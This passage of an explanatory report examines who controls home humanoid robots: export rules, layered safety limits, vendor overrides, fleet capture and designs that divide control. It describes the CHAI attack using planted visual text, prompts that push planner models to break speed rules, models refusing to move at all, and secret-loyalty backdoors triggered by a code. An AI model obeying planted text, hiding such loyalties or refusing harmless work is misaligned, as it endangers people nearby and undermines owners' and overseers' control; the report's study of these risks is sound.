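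The owner would have no obvious way to appeal. The model company could apply for a licence or go to court, but US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, but a ruling could take weeks. In a separate dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026, and a judge blocked parts of the government's action 27 days later. The public lost access to Fable 5 for only 19 days, so a ruling that took as long would have come after access had returned.

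If the planning model's weights were stored on the robot instead, the letter would not affect that copy, but it could stop the company from supplying the model for new robots or sending out improved weights.

But a licence check could extend the effect to existing robots. If each robot had to renew its licence online every 30 days, and the company stopped renewals while the order lasted, about 63% of the robots (19/30) would stop working during a 19-day order, assuming evenly spread renewal dates. The government could also order the vendor to disable the model through an update, as the Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable its recorders, but the government would have to know about the robots first.

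An owner who had downloaded an open planning model to a home computer would be in the strongest position. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework doesn't cover open models. No company serves her copy, so the government could send an order only to her.

Weights are easier to control at a border than cloud access. A company that sends weights abroad has clearly transferred something, but it's unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its server answers a question from abroad, as Harvard Law Review explained. In January 2025 the United States adopted a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but National Law Review found in July 2026 that the rule was still in the regulations and that officials could start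 enforcing it without notice.

### China's draft controls on AI models

China has proposed rules that also distinguish between using a model and receiving a copy. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. It would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The public could comment until November 15. The licence rules weren't yet in force in early December, but since October 16 exporters have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies.

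The commerce ministry explained how it would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model, in answers republished by IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The main question is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. For a robot in Paris, the answers would work out roughly like this:

| How the robot uses the Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
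|---|---|
| It calls a server in China | Not a technology export |
| It calls a server in Europe that the Chinese company owns | An export, but the company may get a licence automatically |
| It calls a server in Europe that a European vendor runs with its own copy | An export that needs a licence |
| It runs a "lightweight" version on board | Not a technology export |
| It runs weights that were already public | Exempt |

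The draft's rules on cloud access are looser because a customer who sends questions to a server never gets the weights. That makes sense for a government that wants to protect its technology, but it favours cloud hosting, which gives the robot's owner the least control.

The exclusion for lightweight models should cover most robots with onboard weights. But the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" in detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to assume that a model qualifies just because they market it for on-device use. A full-size model on an owner's home server would be more likely to need a licence, unless its weights were already public.

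### Would a robot's model be restricted?

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

A model with two trillion parameters won't fit in a home robot any time soon. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,000 gigabytes, nearly eight times the memory of a Jetson Thor.

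The training threshold is also far away for a small model. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as

6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with seven billion parameters would therefore need about

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens

or 2.4 quadrillion. According to ChinaTalk, even the largest Chinese models have used only about a fifth of the threshold amount of computing.

The top-ten condition could apply to a robot model more easily. The rankings can cover specialised abilities as well as overall performance, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to decide them. ChinaTalk thought a high place in even one narrow ranking might be enough. A Chinese VLA that ranked ninth on a laundry-folding test could conceivably need a licence, if officials counted it as a "large model".

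An embodied reasoning model might also fall under a separate entry for AI agents. This entry covers task planning and tool use above certain performance levels, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and a robot's planner does something close to that. Another entry restricts models trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines the term broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This might include a robot's maps of a naval port, though presumably not videos of people folding towels.

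### China's controls on legged robots

On November 30, China announced a separate set of export controls that mention robots directly. From December 29, 2026, exporters need a licence for some legged robots, such as those that weigh at least 80 kilograms with batteries or move at 20 kilometres an hour or more. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reproduced the full text.

Finished two-legged humanoids are mostly exempt from China's export controls. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* attributed this to their limited military use. That may be only part of the reason, because Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* noted that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids. China also makes more than half of the world's humanoid models, so requiring export licences for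 all humanoids would hurt its own companies.

The exemption doesn't cover software and technology, which need a licence if they are specially designed for any type of legged robot. The software includes robot operating systems and platforms that divide work between a server and a robot. The technologies include movement control and task decision-making, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). A VLA built only for humanoids could therefore be covered, while one that also controls robot arms on a workbench might not count as specially designed for legged robots.

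A Chinese vendor may be free to ship a humanoid but need a licence to send it new walking software a month later. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, written before either set of controls, explained that an offline model crosses the border once, inside the machine, but that lawyers disagree about whether each later update is a new export. If it is, a family in Chicago might be able to get an update only if the American waiver covers it and China's commerce ministry licenses it. The ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its rules.

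The vendor can't be sure of avoiding the problem by keeping the software on a server in China. The ministry excluded cloud access when it explained the October draft, but the robot controls fall under separate rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. China's Export Control Law also covers supplying a controlled item to a foreign person, and it's unclear whether using a server to decide a foreign robot's next step counts as doing so.

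### Identity, remote stop and data storage

Governments can also set conditions for the robot itself. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires a serial number or similar identification on each machine. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also let a human supervisor stop it remotely, but the regulation doesn't give the police that power. It excludes many household appliances, so while a humanoid in a warehouse would probably have to comply, it's less clear whether one sold only for housework would.

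South Korea has focused on robots in public places. Since November 2023, robots that meet the country's safety certification rules have been allowed to travel on pavements, and their operators must have insurance. The rules were written with delivery robots in mind, so they matter little to a humanoid used only at home. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of AI in "high-impact" areas such as health care and transport, which do not include housework.

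China's personal information law requires companies that handle data about very large numbers of people to store it in China and pass a government review before sending it abroad. A foreign vendor with many robots in Chinese homes might therefore have to use servers in China. The EU doesn't generally require local storage, but it restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, so some companies find it easier to keep the data in Europe. One example, according to Mondaq, is the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, which built a European data centre and trains models there.

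Keeping a robot's recordings and cloud-hosted model on servers in the family's own country can protect the family from a foreign government, but it also gives their own government easier access to both.

### Comparing the state's options

The table compares what these measures could do to a robot that is already in someone's home.

| Measure | Cloud-hosted model | Onboard model | Speed | Notice or appeal for the owner |
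|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the company serving the model, as in June 2026 | Stops working | Keeps working, unless a licence check fails | Hours | No guaranteed notice, and no obvious appeal |
| China's draft AI controls | Keeps working if the server is in China | Keeps working, but some new weights may need a licence | Not yet in force | The exporter deals with the ministry |
| China's legged-robot controls | Unclear | Keeps working, but updates may need a licence | From December 29, 2026 | The exporter deals with the ministry |
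| US import listing | Keeps working | Keeps working, with updates limited by the waiver | One day after the security determination | A public notice, but only companies can apply for an exemption |
| Court order to the vendor, as in the EchoStar case | Stops working | Stops working if the vendor can still update the robot | 30 days in that case | The vendor can appeal, but the owner isn't normally a party |

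A vendor could protect its customers from an order like the June one by putting a medium-sized planning model on the robot and switching to it whenever the server returns an error. The robot would handle long chores less well, but it would still work. A buyer should ask which company supplies the planning model and whether the vendor has tested a replacement.

The government could also limit the damage by letting vendors keep using a withdrawn model for 30 days, only for household tasks, and requiring them to tell owners when that period will end. The June order was reportedly about hacking, and using a model to work out how a robot should put a cup in a sink poses little risk of that. Someone might still misuse a robot's connection, so officials should be able to end the exception early, but they should have to publish a reason.

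## Whose instructions win when owner, vendor and state disagree

Owners, vendors and governments can want different things from the same robot. Its designers settle many of these conflicts before it leaves the factory, by choosing which instructions can block others.

### The order of obedience

In a typical design, an owner's request has to get through several layers. Each can weaken the request or block it.

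1. The owner asks for something.
2. The vendor's usage policy rules out some requests, and so may the policy of a separate company that supplies the model.
3. The planning model follows safety rules that the vendor has written into its instructions.
4. A separate program, called a safety gate, checks each command on its way to the motors.
5. The motor controllers limit force, speed and the angle of each joint.

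For speed, the result is a minimum:

actual speed = min(requested speed, planner's limit, gate's limit, motor controller's limit)

Suppose the owner asks for 80% of full speed while a visitor is nearby. If the planner's rule allows 30% and the motor controller allows 50%, the robot moves at 30%. If someone prompts the planner to drop its rule, the motor controller still limits the robot to 50%. The limits closest to the motors are therefore the hardest to override with instructions.

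*PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a robot operating system that keeps torque limits, collision detection and hardware emergency stops active on the robot even when the software above them fails. 1X's NEO has capped motor force and software speed limits for tight spaces, according to Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*. 1X also lists a head injury criterion, which estimates how badly a blow would injure someone's head, of below 250 for NEO. US car crash tests generally allow up to 700. A soft, weak arm protects a child regardless of whose instructions the robot follows. Speed limits in software give less assurance, because an update can raise them.

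Rules in the planning model are even less reliable. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models five rules for directing a Unitree G1 and told them the rules override any operator's command. The robot could move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was less than a metre away, and had to stop when a person was less than half a metre away. The other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

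In one experiment, four small models went through 40 sessions of 100 commands each, with invented sensor readings instead of a real robot. Some commands told the model to ignore the speed limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. Shortening the conversation history while leaving the rules unchanged raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 3.8 violations to 7.2.

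Much stronger models now exist, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the error rates. Only Gemini consistently slowed the robot to 30% when that was all the rule required. The other models sometimes refused to move it at all, which is safe but makes the robot useless to the person beside it.

A gate can block a faulty command before it reaches the robot, so the system doesn't rely on the model to follow its instructions. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compared two versions of a system for directing a team of robots. Both used the same prompt, but only one had a gate. The version without a gate sent the robots 23% of the faulty steps, such as calls to skills a robot didn't have, and the version with a gate sent none. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), only a gate can approve movement commands, based on a calculation of where the robot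 could end up. These gates check things that software can measure, and it's much harder to write one for dangers such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler.

Vendors still depend on the model to judge whether an instruction is harmful, and models judge worse when they control movement directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a simulated test of seven leading models. They refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when the request and the answer were both in ordinary text, 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18% to 19% when they set the positions of its hand or joints directly. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse in conversation, which may explain the difference.

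People with no authority over a robot can also get it to follow their instructions. In an attack called CHAI, researchers hijacked robots by placing misleading text where their cameras would see it. A robot should treat a sign on the wall as information about the room, but a model that reads both signs and requests as text can mistake a sign for a request.

### Rules that an owner can't lift

According to Road to VR, 1X's chief executive says NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. These limits and the initial ban on cooking protect the family, but they also stop a competent adult from letting her robot carry a warm casserole. 1X (2026) says NEO's safety-critical functions run on its onboard computer, so the rules will probably still apply if she disconnects the router.

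A usage policy often works differently, by making the customer pay for misuse later. For example, the lease for Spot lets Boston Dynamics refuse warranty cover for defects caused by using the robot outside its intended purposes, but the robot may still carry out the forbidden task.

The company that supplies the planning model can also set rules for its use. Google DeepMind forbids customers to use Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, including in places where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Almost any home humanoid could damage property, so a vendor that built one around ER 2 would need to put the essential safety limits outside the model, and might need Google's agreement as well.

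Google has nevertheless worked to make ER 2 a better supervisor. Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls involving the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it's unsure, but gives no scores for it. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models on two other benchmarks, which test how well a model follows safety instructions and notices nearby people. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' ability to detect people and stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

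Asking for help is a valuable part of the new benchmark. A robot that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only dangerous actions. A robot that asks "Is the pan still hot?" leaves more of the decision to its owner than one that refuses.

Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* described Microsoft's plan for AI that stays controllable and subordinate to people. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

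A robot that followed such a code would stop halfway through the laundry when told to, as it clearly should, but a duty to accept shutdown doesn't settle whose command counts. A vendor could build a robot that always obeyed the vendor's stop command and sometimes ignored the owner's. In a home, anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot, including a guest who has never used the app, but only the owner and people she trusts should be able to start it again. This would let a burglar stop it too, which is a minor drawback.

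### Three reasons for the same refusal

An owner asks her humanoid robot to carry a hot pan to the table, and it doesn't move. The vendor may have forbidden it to handle hot objects. Someone with higher access may have overridden her, for example by suspending her account. Or the model may be behaving in a way nobody intended. Bajrami and colleagues looked for one such error, in which the model keeps refusing to move after a person who was too close has stepped away.

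| Cause | What she may notice | Evidence that would settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule the vendor set | The same refusal every time, on every robot with that version | The rule, and a log entry showing that it applied | The vendor, unless it publishes the rule |
| An override | A sudden change on one account or in one country | A record of the command, who sent it and on what authority | The vendor or model supplier, and perhaps a government |
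| Behaviour nobody chose | Refusals that depend on wording, lighting or where the pan is | The model version and its exact inputs, replayed many times | Whoever hosts the model or can copy it from the robot |

She can do some detective work herself. Suppose a firm rule would make the robot refuse every time, while a quirk of the model would make it refuse 30% of the time. If she asks in five different ways and it refuses each time, a quirk would have produced that result with a probability of only

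0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

The result is therefore about 400 times more likely under the rule, if the five attempts are independent. They may not be, since the same strange shadow on the pan could cause the same error every time. She should also try a cold pan in another room. If the robot obeys once, she can rule out a fixed ban on pans in the motor controller or gate, but the planner may still have a rule that doesn't always take effect.

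Disconnecting the robot from the internet can help identify an override. If it carries the pan offline but not online, the cause is probably on a server. But the test doesn't work on a robot with a cloud-hosted planner, which can't do the chore offline at all, and it can miss a command that the vendor sent last week if that command is still stored on the robot.

The vendor could end most of this guesswork by keeping a log that the owner can read. For each refusal, the log would list the layer that caused it, the rule or command involved, and the software and model versions. A log can't explain why a neural network mistook a cold pan for a hot one. The vendor might replay the scene a thousand times and learn only how often the mistake happens. If Google hosts the planner, the vendor might not be able to replay the scene on the same version after Google retires it.

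An override can also make a robot act. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar imagined police ordering a 1X operator to use the robot to search its owner's drawers while she was out shopping. The user conceded that this wasn't legal but thought it was technically possible. In practice, the owner would rely on 1X's promise that no operator connects without her permission.

In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the FBI couldn't make a company eavesdrop on people through its in-car assistance system, but only because the eavesdropping stopped the company from providing the service its customer had paid for. That reasoning may not protect the owner of a humanoid robot, which could probably record a conversation while continuing its work. Courts can also order companies to keep such surveillance secret, so an owner under surveillance might not be allowed to see the entry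 in the robot's log.

### One company's million robots

A vendor that can override one robot can usually override them all. Flaws in Unitree and DJI robots accidentally gave outsiders the kind of access to whole fleets that vendors have by design. If a million homes had humanoid robots that accepted updates from one company, its leaders, or someone who had taken control of it, could direct all those robots together.

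On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Elon Musk said a software update could turn millions of Tesla cars into self-driving ones, according to CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025). Speaking later about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, he said he didn't "feel comfortable building that robot army" without "at least a strong influence", according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*.

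Musk was arguing for a stake of at least 20% in Tesla and urging shareholders to approve a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, which they did that November. He may have meant "army" as a joke or as a vivid word for a lot of robots, and he was asking for influence over the company, not direct command of its products. But he was right that whoever controls the company will have a great deal of control over the robots, which is a good reason to ask whether anyone, including Musk, should have that much.

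In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replace those people could remove this check. The report describes three dangers: leaders could staff the army and government with AI openly loyal to them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

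A secret loyalty is the most relevant of these to a robot's updates. Someone with access to training could teach a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal, and then to follow that person's orders. The report's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Ordinary testing is a poor defence, because if the signal is one of 100 million possible codes, a million random tests have only a 1% chance of finding it. A model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to its successors by helping to train them.

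The report recommends that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Home robots would be poorly suited to a coup. 1X's NEO is light and soft and needs recharging, and a family could push it over or lock it in the garage. At its planned rate of 100,000 robots a year, 1X would also need ten years to make a million. The argument that robots could enable a coup is much stronger for armed police and military robots.

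A captured fleet could film opposition politicians at home, unlock doors for the police, or stop working for people who joined a protest, all without fighting anyone. Most of this requires cameras and a connection more than strength, and robot vacuums in millions of homes already have both. Buying from many vendors would help, as the Forethought report suggests for governments, but only if the vendors are independent. If ten brands share one cloud-hosted planner, whoever controls the planner can control all ten brands' robots.

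Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that misused or misaligned robots could cause irreversible physical harm on a large scale, and that widespread automation could concentrate power. They have an interest in drawing attention to these risks because they are launching an organisation to study them, but they also admit that the field has no settled answers.

A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it. They would therefore make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. Similarly, a vendor that removed every way for owners and its own staff to stop a fleet of robots would also remove the protection against behaviour that nobody chose.

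### Why a vendor should sometimes win

A robot that answers only to its owner has dangers of its own. Suppose an update leaves 100,000 humanoids with a fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 days of use. That is ten injuries a day. If the vendor can stop every robot within an hour of discovering the fault, it can expect 0.4 more injuries. If it has to ask owners to switch their robots off, and half of those still running go off each day, it can expect

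10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

Some owners would be on holiday while a house-sitter used the robot, and some would never read the message.

The owner may also be a danger to other people in the home. A violent man could tell a humanoid to stand in front of a door, follow his partner from room to room or take her phone. If he holds the only account and the design gives the owner full control, she has no control over the robot. The refusal rates in *When the World Is the Test Suite* suggest that she couldn't count on the model to protect her, especially if he knew how to control the joints directly. Limits on force wouldn't help much either, because a robot can block a door without using much force.

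If the vendor could stop the robot when she or the police asked, she would have some protection. Shutting it down might not stop someone who could build a replacement, like the man with the motorised rifle whom OpenAI cut off. But many violent people aren't engineers, and a shutdown would be worth having if it stopped most of them.

These are good arguments for letting a vendor stop a robot, but much weaker ones for letting it steer the robot or look through its cameras. A vendor could spot abuse early by watching every home, but that would put millions of families under surveillance to catch a few offenders. It should act on reports instead. If a vendor could only stop robots, someone who took control of it could still do real harm, especially to disabled people who rely on their robots, but couldn't turn the robots against anyone.

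### Designs that divide control

Several designs would keep some of the vendor's ability to act in an emergency without letting it do everything else.

| Design | Which powers it moves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch that software can't disable | The power to stop, to anyone in the room | Someone has to be there |
| Updates that need the owner's consent | Part of the power to change, to the owner | She can rarely judge new weights |
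| Split signing keys | The power to change, from the vendor to a group | She still can't install her own model |
| A public log of updates | Some of the power to keep others out, to owners and researchers | A listed update can still be harmful |
| A remote channel that can only stop the robot | The power to keep others out, to the owner. The vendor shares the power to stop | A false alarm can disable every robot |

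The off switch is the simplest case, but a humanoid shouldn't collapse onto the child who presses it. The button could tell the balance controller to sit the robot down and also start a separate timer that cuts power to the motors after ten seconds. The timer has to be a circuit that no update can change, so that the robot will stop even if its software is faulty or malicious, though it may fall. Every home humanoid should have this kind of switch, whatever else its vendor decides.

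Requiring the owner's consent works well for updates that add new chores, but badly when a fault needs an urgent response. In urgent cases, the vendor could be allowed to impose a temporary restriction, such as a lower top speed, that expires after 72 hours unless the owner accepts it or a safety regulator extends it. Applying the same time limit to remote stops would keep the vendor from turning an emergency measure into lasting control over whether the robot runs.

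With split keys, the robot accepts an update only if enough key holders sign it. The vendor, an independent testing laboratory and a consumer group might each hold one key, with any two sufficient. If each has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

compared with 5% for a single key. Two signatures also let fixes continue if one holder closes. But the thefts may not be independent, and one government could order all three to sign if they were in the same country. The holders also need the time and skill to test what they sign. A laboratory that approved every file within a minute would add little.

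A public log would make secret updates harder. The vendor would publish the hash of each update in a list that nobody can alter without detection, and the robot would reject any file that wasn't on it. Browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for the certificates that identify websites. The vendor could no longer send special software to one politician's robot without leaving a public trace. The log wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty in an update that everyone received, though it would preserve evidence of which version each robot had installed. It also wouldn't cover changes to a cloud-hosted model.

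None of these designs gives the owner more power to direct her robot. To give her that power, the vendor would have to separate rules that protect other people from rules that mainly protect the owner or the robot. Rules that protect other people should be hard to remove, but the owner should be able to lift the others after a clear warning. She could then have the robot carry her casserole, though it would still refuse to block a door against her guests.
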